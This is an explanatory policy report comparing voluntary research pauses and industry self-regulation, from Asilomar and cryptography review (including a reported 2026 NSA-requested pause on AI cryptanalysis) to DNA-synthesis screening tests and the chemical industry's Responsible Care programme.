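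Critics such as the historian Susan Wright argue that the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA narrowed its agenda to keep control of it. They left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, and treated the problem as one of laboratory safety, which biologists could solve themselves. Almost all the participants were life scientists. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that year that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Many biologists lobbied against the recombinant DNA bills that Congress considered in 1977 and 1978, and none became law.

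The critics are right about the agenda, and its omission of weapons was a serious gap for dual-use technology. At about the time of the Berg letter, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that applied the new genetics to weapons. Discussing weapons at Asilomar would hardly have stopped this work, since the Biological Weapons Convention already banned it and did not stop it. But the Soviet programme means that the pause held only among scientists who worked in the open.

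It is harder to show that avoiding legislation was the main motive. The scientists asked for the pause before Congress had taken much interest, and it delayed them in a race for important discoveries. Fear of legislation better explains what they did after 1976. Issues in Science and Technology takes a middle position, that the biologists' self-policing was a small part of a longer negotiation that also included city governments such as Cambridge's, in Massachusetts. Britain, by contrast, required scientists to notify the authorities of such work from 1978. Neither country had a known disaster, but the experiments turned out to be safer than Berg had feared, so the lack of disasters is weak evidence about which approach was better.

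### Cryptography, 1981 and 2026

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA) had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography in the United States. Then academics began to publish, and in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The agency feared that such research would help foreign governments protect their messages. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had tried to patent. It lifted the order after protests.

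NSA director Bobby Inman then sought a voluntary arrangement. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that the country needed open research to protect civilian data.

Some researchers sent their papers to the US National Security Agency (NSA), but the practice faded during the 1980s. Banks and computer companies wanted good encryption, the number of researchers was growing, and those outside the United States had no reason to consult an American spy agency. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, on new encryption methods. Someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. The breach was public,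 but the arrangement had no penalty for it.

The dispute of December 2026 involved far fewer organisations. VandeHei traces it to private conversations that began in the summer, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

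In a Reuters story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two unnamed sources said that all three companies had paused at the agency's request. One said that Anthropic had been holding back since October, and both said that Google had more or less stopped in November. Constantin (2026) notes in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that nobody had previously reported Google's pause.

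The companies' own account is narrower. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

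DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the NSA did not say whether it had asked for a pause, despite the denial that Barrett reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work was done. The evidence for a pause is therefore fairly strong, but it comes from anonymous sources, and the terms are unknown.

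Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, objected to any slowdown in research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but opposes slowing the discoveries themselves. People trust a cipher because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would leave less reason for trust. Goldwasser also thinks no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument is a standard one among cryptographers.

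Whether a pause helps depends on the danger it is meant to reduce. If the danger is that Chinese researchers will make the same discovery independently, an American pause does nothing to stop them. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. But VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the work, and a pause reduces that danger because China cannot steal an attack that a company has not developed. The pause might also give defenders time to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, but a 90-day lead may not last that long.

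Withholding the methods is easier to defend than stopping the work. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described Claude's attacks on two algorithms. These attacks threatened no system in use. The company published similar results on 30 November but withheld the findings that affected systems in use. This distinction is sensible and compatible with Goldwasser's argument.

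The voluntary phase may not last. According to Geo News, the NSA was considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography, limits on what customers can do with AI models in this field, and a requirement or arrangement that would give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these measures would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One source said some foreign cryptographers could be barred from seeing their own work. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian predicted the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. The American government's attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s failed.

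### The H5N1 influenza pause, 2012–13

Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin carried out the ferret experiments on H5N1 bird flu in 2011. An American advisory board recommended that journals leave out the details. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments to allow time for discussion. They extended the pause and ended it in January 2013.

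No flu researcher is known to have broken the agreement. Few laboratories had the necessary skills and high-security facilities, and most of their leaders had signed. These laboratories also depended on public money, much of it American, so anyone who broke the agreement would have risked losing future grants and angering colleagues. A secret experiment would have been hard to detect, but flu researchers gain little from results they cannot publish.

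A year without a breach is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem. If each of the 39 signatories had independently had a 2% chance of breaking the pause in any one year, the pause would have had about a 45% chance of lasting the first year (0.98^39) and about a 0.04% chance of lasting ten. The same group might have been unable to maintain a permanent ban.

The pause also began after the crucial experiments were over. The advisory board changed its mind in March 2012, and both teams published their work in full that spring and summer. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending the final paper abroad, then granted it. The pause therefore did not keep the results secret, though it gave governments time to write rules for later work.

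The United States already had a law on who could hold dangerous pathogens. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) traces it to a 1995 case in which an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria, which no law forbade him to have. The first rules, in 1997, covered only laboratories that sent or received such agents. When the FBI wanted a list of every laboratory with anthrax after the 2001 letter attacks, the official list was probably incomplete because it left out laboratories that had made no transfers since 1997. Congress closed that gap in 2002, and by the end of 2012 the programme covered more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people.

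Laboratories had to register to work with avian influenza, except for its milder strains. But registration mainly covered who could work with the virus and how securely, not whether they should make it spread more easily. The American government began to address this in March 2012, when it required federal agencies to review research on 15 pathogens and toxins for possible misuse. In 2013 it added a review for H5N1 projects seeking funding from the health department.

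In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government went further and stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the funding pause in 2017 and introduced a new review. In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until officials replaced the existing policy. These rules work mainly through grants, so they have little effect on privately funded laboratories. They have also changed so often that researchers can hardly have known what to expect, and this failure of central regulation was not caused by the scientists' own pause.

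### Gene-edited babies, 2018

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place, and a change made in an early embryo can pass to the resulting person's descendants. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until the safety problems had been solved and society broadly agreed. The norm rested on the expectation that serious scientists would respect it, as nobody had signed a formal moratorium.

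In November 2018 a journalist found documents about an embryo-editing trial in an online Chinese registry. Within days, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. The norm had lasted about three years. By then, many fertility clinics and laboratories had the necessary skills, because gene editing had become cheap and the other steps were routine in fertility treatment.

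Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plan or the pregnancy, and some urged him to stop, but none made it public. By the time the births became known, it was too late to prevent the harm. Some of the scientists later said they had not known whom to tell. There was nowhere to report a breach of the norm, so those who detected this one had, or thought they had, little power to act on it.

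Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade fertility clinics from altering embryos in this way but carried no clear criminal penalty. Prosecutors instead charged He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China then made implanting an edited human embryo a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

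Nearly every scientist who could have done the same held back, and condemnation was swift, so the case does not prove, as is often claimed, that scientific norms are useless. But commercial interest continued. By 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing, and three professional and industry bodies had called for a ten-year moratorium on its use in pregnancy. The norm has survived this single breach, but the case showed that it could do little to stop a determined researcher.

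### Mirror life, 2024–26

Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other, and living things consistently use one form of each. Chemists can make small mirror-image molecules, some of which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of such molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the warning.

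"Confronting risks of mirror life", published in *Science* in 2024, recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to support attempts, unless new evidence showed it would be safe. The signatories included people who had hoped to make mirror cells themselves, such as Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that line of work. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Such an early stage is an unusually good time to ask for restraint, because nobody has to abandon a nearly finished project and no company depends on one.

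As of December 2026, the norm against making mirror bacteria is still young. Scientists have discussed it at several international meetings, and in 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid states to make mirror bacteria as weapons, but no treaty forbids laboratories to make them out of curiosity, which leaves funders as the main safeguard. An open attempt would probably be noticed early because it would take many steps and a large supply of unusual chemicals, but a secret state programme might not be.

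Scientists disagree most about where the forbidden work should begin. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, would make useful mirror molecules easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a leading researcher in the field in China, has argued against stopping work on mirror molecules. If only the finished bacterium is forbidden, researchers could do almost everything needed to make one without breaking the norm. Forbidding the mirror ribosome too would give more warning but prevent more of the useful research.

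### The cases compared

The table separates the two attempts in nuclear physics and the two in cryptography, because they worked differently.

| Case | Who could break it | Would a breach show? | Backstop | How long it lasted | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, appeal to authors (1939) | Dozens of laboratories | Yes, on publication | None | About two months | Very little |
| Fission, review for journals (1940–42) | A few editors, and authors who went elsewhere | Yes, on publication | None until the Manhattan Project | About two years | Plutonium results stayed secret; Soviet physicists noticed the gap |
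| Recombinant DNA (1974–75) | A small, well-connected field | Usually, on publication | Research funders | Seven months | NIH guidelines |
| Cryptography, review by the NSA (1981) | Any author | Yes, on publication | None that covered most papers | Faded during the 1980s | Very little |
| Cryptography and AI (2026) | A few leading companies, then their rivals | Not from outside | The NSA, with unclear powers | Reportedly since October 2026 | Methods withheld; formal rules under discussion |
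| H5N1 influenza (2012–13) | A few dozen researchers | On publication | Funders and pathogen law | One year | Government review of risky research |
| Gene-edited babies (2015–18) | Many clinics and laboratories | Only after the births, to the public | Weak guidelines and general criminal law | About three years | A specific crime in China |
| Mirror life (2024–) | Nobody yet | Probably, if the work is open | Mainly funders | Two years so far | Some researchers changed course |

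The pauses on recombinant DNA and H5N1 research held best. Both involved a small field, a funder that everyone needed and a short period of restraint. It is impossible to say which of these mattered most, because they occurred together and there are so few cases. The short period may explain a good deal, since a researcher can put off an experiment for a year without giving up the discovery. The fission case supports this explanation, because physicists could accept a delay in publication once they knew that they would keep the credit.

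These cases are also a poor sample. People remember them because a famous scientist was involved or because something went wrong. A researcher who quietly drops a dangerous idea leaves no record, and neither does a private appeal that everyone ignores. The true success rate of voluntary restraint could therefore be higher or lower than these six cases suggest.

The cases are also not independent. Berg and Baltimore helped to organise an early meeting on gene editing in 2015, and scientists marked Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025 with a conference where mirror life was on the agenda. Later groups copied a method they believed had worked, so their use of it is not further evidence that it works.

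## Covert tests and adoption data on the screening of DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order voluntarily agree to turn down certain sales. Outsiders can place orders to test whether the companies do so, but nobody could test the scientists' pauses this way.

### How suppliers check an order

A biologist who needs a gene usually buys it by uploading its DNA sequence to a supplier's website. The supplier then makes the molecule and ships it. According to IFP, a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. Many companies also sell oligonucleotides (oligos), which are much shorter strands, and some manufacturers sell benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

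The supplier checks both the sequence and the customer for each order. Software compares the sequence, and the proteins it would encode, with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so a trained person has to review the doubtful matches. To check the customer, the supplier confirms that the person and the institution exist, searches sanctions lists and, if the sequence is worrying, asks what it is for. The customer matters because a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order a gene that no one should send to a private flat.

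US federal law has long restricted some of this material but does not require companies to screen their orders. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that anyone who makes or holds certain complete viral genomes, or DNA that encodes certain toxins, needs government authorisation. Export rules cover more material, and in 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission. But companies can lawfully sell many fragments of dangerous genomes within the United States.

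### The International Gene Synthesis Consortium

In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* bought a piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. The piece contained only 78 of the genome's roughly 185,000 bases, but the story embarrassed the industry. That summer seven companies formed an association and worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. The association relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

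Five German companies formed a second association in 2007 and drafted a code that required human experts to review suspicious matches, which was expensive. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper method that compared orders automatically with a fixed list, without expert review. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics pointed out that many companies already did better, and the two manufacturers dropped the idea within months. In November 2009 they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with a protocol very similar to the German one.

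This episode is good evidence for the optimistic view of self-governance, because competition between schemes raised the standard when it could easily have lowered it. It also involved a few well-known companies arguing in public, the conditions in which concern for reputation works best.

IGSC members promise to screen every gene order and every customer, keep records for eight years, refuse and report suspicious orders, and obey the relevant laws. They supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit or industrial laboratories. Since 2024 the protocol has also barred sales of such DNA to resellers who do not identify the final users and show that they comply. A company must show that it can screen before it joins, but the IGSC did not retest members afterwards, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) by EBRC, an American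 non-profit research consortium.

Estimates of the IGSC's coverage depend heavily on whether one counts capacity or companies. Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* reported that the five founders said they had about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members, which would be about 12% of the roughly 200 companies that IFP now counts, even if all 23 made gene-length DNA. Capacity indicates how many legitimate orders get checked, but the number of companies matters more for security because an attacker needs only one that doesn't screen.

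The American government also chose a voluntary approach. Its biosecurity advisers had recommended in 2006 that it require common screening standards and tie research grants to using suppliers that met them. Officials preferred guidance because they could update it more easily than a law and would need no new regulator. In 2010 the Department of Health and Human Services issued guidance asking suppliers of double-stranded DNA to check sequences and customers, and to contact the FBI if they couldn't resolve a concern. Some people in the industry thought it was weaker than what they were already doing. Although officials had chosen guidance partly because it was easier to update, the department did not issue a revised version until 2023.

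In 2015, a report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that voluntary compliance was widespread. A covert test in 2023 gave a much worse impression.

### The MIT test and what it measured

Kevin Esvelt's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the test with the FBI's approval. UNMC dates the screening practices the test examined to October 2023. Esvelt told a US Senate committee in written testimony that 36 of the 38 suppliers shipped the DNA his team ordered (Esvelt 2024).

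Membership of the IGSC seems to have made little difference. An opinion article in DC Journal reports that 12 of 13 members (92%) shipped the DNA, which implies that 24 of 25 non-members (96%) did too. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from membership, but the results are hard to reconcile with a large one.

It is less clear what the suppliers did wrong. A company's software might have missed the match, or the company might have noticed it and shipped anyway because the customer looked respectable or the material was legal to sell. Better software would fix only the first of these problems. Careful customer checks would deal with a plausible impostor, but only a supplier's management or a legislature can change a policy of knowingly shipping legal fragments. MIT's researchers described the result as a failure of screening practices, which is a fair description of the outcome,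 but the shipment count does not show which of these causes led to it.

IFP's report says that the method was "hotly debated" and that several unpublished studies, designed with industry and government, support the general finding that screening was inadequate. Its writers worked on one of these studies and reviewed evidence from two others, carried out in 2023 and 2024. They kept the results private to avoid telling attackers which suppliers were weak, so outsiders cannot check the results.

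Together, the tests make it very likely that screening in 2023 was poor across much of the industry. They are a bad guide to the exact refusal rate, because the 38 suppliers were about a fifth of the market and nothing suggests that they were a random sample. Developers have since improved their screening tools. Testers would learn more by including some orders that the supplier had a clear legal duty to refuse, asking each supplier afterwards whether it had noticed anything, and recording whether those that refused told the police. As the coverage calculation showed, a refusal achieves much less if the customer can quietly try the next company.

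In 2004, the geneticist George Church proposed addressing that problem with a clearinghouse that would investigate suspicious orders, look for related orders at other companies and alert the authorities. More than twenty years later, IFP describes only early efforts to build one. Companies are wary of reporting paying customers, who expect their designs to be kept confidential, and mistrust between the United States and China makes it even harder to share information across borders.

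### Why suppliers leave out the checks

Suppliers can now check sequences cheaply, using free software that screens thousands of bases per second. One free tool, SecureDNA, compares orders in encrypted form so that customers need not reveal their designs. IFP argues that no supplier can credibly cite cost or technical difficulty as a reason to skip sequence checks.

Checking the customer costs more because somebody has to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, at equal or better accuracy. For a new customer's single $70 order, the human check would cost 20% of the price and the AI-assisted one less than 2%. For a regular customer who places fifty orders, even the human check comes to about 28 cents per order. The expense is therefore highest, relative to the order, for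 small, unfamiliar buyers, who are also the ones most worth checking.

Experts' wages have not fallen along with the price of DNA, so they now make up a larger share of the total cost. Suppliers told the American government this when it asked for comments in 2020. Careful companies also lose some customers, which the cost per check doesn't include. A false alarm delays an honest scientist's order, and a rival that doesn't check orders can deliver sooner. Companies lose more customers this way when they screen more cautiously.

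Most of the benefit of screening goes to people who will never buy DNA, and two features of the market make this free-rider problem worse. First, nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so managers have no disaster to point to. Second, if somebody did, investigators might be unable to trace the material to its maker unless the maker had kept good records. A careless DNA supplier can therefore reasonably expect to stay anonymous, whereas the chemical companies that tightened their safety practices after Bhopal knew that the public could see whose plant had leaked.

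In June 2026 scientists, technology executives and former White House officials backed the suppliers' requests for regulation in an open letter (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). The signatories included David Baker, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, favour a mandate but warn that it could entrench the largest companies, which find compliance easiest. They suggest clear public standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small suppliers can buy screening if they can't afford to build their own.

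### What happened when governments stepped in

France has gone further than most countries in regulating the material itself. Its public health code requires a permit from the national medicines agency to make, hold or transfer listed microbes and toxins, as well as some of their genetic material. A supplier that sends a listed fragment to someone without a permit breaks the law, which removes much of the ambiguity that surrounded the MIT test. The rule's effect on screening is harder to measure. According to IFP, the whole European Union has only about 22 gene-length suppliers, so any comparison of French practice before and after the rule would rest on a handful of companies, and these may also screen to satisfy customers abroad.

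The United States instead attached a condition to research funding. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened orders, though a supplier's own declaration was enough. IFP credits the framework with increasing adoption in America and abroad, but says later covert tests found that some companies that claimed to screen did it badly.

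The requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They took about eighteen months, during which suppliers could not know what the government would require. The IGSC's own protocol, updated in September 2024, remained in place throughout, so the voluntary scheme proved more durable than the government's.

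The replacement came out on 5 November 2026 as NSTM-6, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, summarises the policy's main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen orders of 50 nucleotides (single units of DNA or RNA) or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. New benchtop machines must not run any job that such software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

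NSTM-6 also replaces self-declaration with tests. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and run its own covert tests of software and suppliers. Screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which partly addresses Church's earlier concern. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. A false claim of compliance may also count as fraud against the government. The duties take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027.

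The policy exempts privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, as well as most amateur laboratories. This is an odd gap for a security measure, because people with federal grants are already among the easiest customers to identify. The policy will stop an attacker only if suppliers apply the same checks to everyone else, which it encourages but does not require. Suppliers have some reason to do so. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that about 75% of American life-science research is federally funded, so few suppliers can ignore that market, and a company that has installed verified software can screen private orders at little extra cost. Customer checks are more expensive, so a company trying to save money on private orders would probably cut those. Suppliers with no federally funded customers have little reason to change.

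Experts welcomed the policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which draws on an article in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder, but criticised its exemption for very short pieces of DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, since it encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back.

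A more basic question is how long screening will remain useful. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that scientists are getting better at assembling long DNA from short pieces, so checks on gene-length orders alone are no longer enough. They also think that many current screening methods may need repairs to cope with AI agents. Their employer, Sentinel Bio, has committed heavily to screening, which makes their admission that it could become less robust than they had hoped somewhat more credible. They still expect technical fixes to work, and Sentinel Bio is expanding its work on other controls, such as checks on contract laboratories and on sales of live pathogens.

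Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening requirements to private sales. An act of Congress would also last longer than NSTM-6, which a future president can revise alone. NTI wants Congress to merge the bills into one law that covers every supplier and requires the Commerce Department to write binding rules within a year. Neither bill has passed, and both will lapse if they are still pending when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

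The table combines IFP's estimates of where gene-length suppliers are with the legal position in each place.

| Place | Share of suppliers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 33% | No national screening rule, but some of the largest suppliers belong to the IGSC |
| United States | 25% | Binding on federally funded buyers, in full from October 2027; wider bills pending |
| European Union | 11% | Proposed law for all sellers, with audits and fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
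| Elsewhere | 31% | Voluntary guidance in the United Kingdom, where the government has called mandatory screening a priority; a stalled bill in New Zealand |

If the American bills and the European law both passed, about 72 of the 200 suppliers would have to screen. Even if all of them complied, reaching IFP's target of 80% would take another 88 of the remaining 128, or 69%. Some of those will screen because they want to sell to Americans and Europeans. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States accounts for 30–40% of the world's purchases and think that access to this market could spread screening without a treaty. That is plausible for large exporters such as China's BGI, which already belongs to the IGSC, but less so for small companies that sell mainly to local customers.

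### Undercover tests of radioactive licensing

A legal mandate doesn't guarantee that checks work. Radioactive materials used in medicine and industry could also be used in a "dirty bomb", and American buyers need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or a state regulator. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has repeatedly sent undercover investigators to test this system. In 2007 they obtained a genuine licence for a sham company. The commission tightened its procedures, but in 2016 investigators obtained another licence in one of three attempts. In a test reported in 2022, they used forged licences to buy radioactive material from two suppliers.

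Comparing one failure in three with 36 out of 38 would make the regulators look better than the evidence justifies, because three attempts are too few to give a reliable rate and the investigators were testing a different kind of check. But officials did stop two of the three attempts in 2016, so the system had some value. The results were also easier to interpret than MIT's because the law limited who could have the material. Granting a licence to a sham company was therefore clearly a failure, and nobody could reply that the sale had been legal.

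The same public body also audited the controls on radioactive materials repeatedly over fifteen years, published its findings and made recommendations that the regulator had to answer. The later audits revealed that the first fixes had been insufficient, though they did not keep the system secure. The DNA industry has had no such audits. The IGSC tested companies when they joined, and MIT's researchers had no authority to make any supplier change its practice. NIST could take on the auditors' role for DNA screening, but NSTM-6 makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding".

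## Statistical comparisons of firms inside and outside voluntary safety schemes

MIT's covert test included only 13 members of the gene synthesis consortium, too few to show whether membership makes a company more careful. The American chemical industry is a much larger sample. Its bigger plants must report toxic emissions and serious accidents to the government, and only some plants belong to companies in Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary safety programme. Economists have therefore been able to compare thousands of plants inside and outside the programme over many years.

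### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* reports that between 1988 and 2001, plants owned by members of a safety programme had 1.59 serious accidents per 100 plants a year, 42% more than the 1.12 at other plants. An accident counted as serious if it killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants were also larger and more often in the dirtier branches of the industry, so they would probably have had more accidents even if their owners had not joined.

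Firms choose whether to join a voluntary scheme, and their reasons may also affect their safety results. Economists call this self-selection. It can make a scheme look better than it is, because firms with careful managers may join when they already meet the standard, or worse, because firms with bad records may join to get help or improve their image. Researchers can adjust for a firm's size and products, but they can't adjust for its managers' attitude to safety if nobody has recorded it.

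One solution is an instrumental variable, which affects whether a firm joins but has no other effect on the result. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* gives the example of a company such as Dow Chemical with plants in New Jersey and Louisiana. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up the New Jersey plant, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. Dow may then join, making the Louisiana plant a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

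In the simplest version of the method, the effect of joining is the difference in results divided by the difference in membership. Suppose that pressure elsewhere raises membership from 30% to 50% among otherwise similar plants, and that their average pollution is 2% higher as a result. The estimated effect of joining is then a rise in pollution of about 10% at the plants that joined because of the pressure (2% ÷ 0.2). The division also magnifies errors. If half of the 2% increase came from something other than joining, the true effect of joining would be only 5%.

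A before-and-after design compares how much each group's accident rate changed after the rules changed. If members go from ten accidents a year to six while non-members go from eight to five, the estimated effect of the programme is the members' drop of four minus the non-members' drop of three, or one fewer accident a year. This removes any fixed difference between the groups, but it assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the programme.

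### Responsible Care without penalties

The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Bhopal disaster caused much of the decline, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

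The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers and neighbours. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes prescribed procedures and left each company to set its own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not say how much, so a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

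Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had not expelled any. One of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

In 1992 campaigners phoned 192 members' plants with nine questions to test one of the programme's promises, that members would tell the public about their safety policies. Only 58% of the plants responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the test in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to give the information. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) recount these tests in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* and find this unsurprising, since the reviews were not audits and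 did not look for broken rules.

### What happened to pollution

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with those of similar-sized plants in the same branch of the industry. In 1990 only 130 of the companies were members, but they owned about a third of the plants.

Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join the scheme, as were those that depended most on chemicals. This fits the theory that firms with the most to lose will help maintain a shared reputation. But companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join, as adverse selection predicts. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may instead have reported their emissions more carefully.

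The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but members did not lead the improvement. In one of King and Lenox's models, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about two. A stricter model, which compared each company with its own past, showed no significant difference. However, few companies joined or left during the period, so there was little data from which to detect one.

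Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables to deal with self-selection. Their final study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Average pollution was falling by 4% a year, so the estimated increase offset between three and four years of average decline.

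The 15.9% figure depends heavily on the method, so it would be unwise to put much weight on it. An earlier version of the study, with 2,735 plants, found no significant effect on air pollution per employee in its main models. Plausible effects ranged from a 2% fall to a 12% rise, although some other models showed rises of 7–9%. Neither version found the reduction that the programme had promised, and neither did King and Lenox.

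### What happened to accidents

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 serious accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%.

The instrument was the share of a company's toxic emissions that legally counted as hazardous air pollutants. Companies already had to control these, so those with a large share could meet Responsible Care's pollution code at little extra cost and had more reason to join. The economists argue that equipment for cleaning exhaust gases does nothing to prevent explosions or falls. This is plausible, but a company that emits more hazardous gases may also handle more dangerous chemicals. The economists adjusted for overall pollution, which may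 not fully solve this problem.

The table gives their estimates of how often accidents would happen at members' plants with and without the programme.

| Accidents per 100 members' plants a year | Without the programme | With it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Process accidents and breaches of rules that the codes cover | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 (not significant) |

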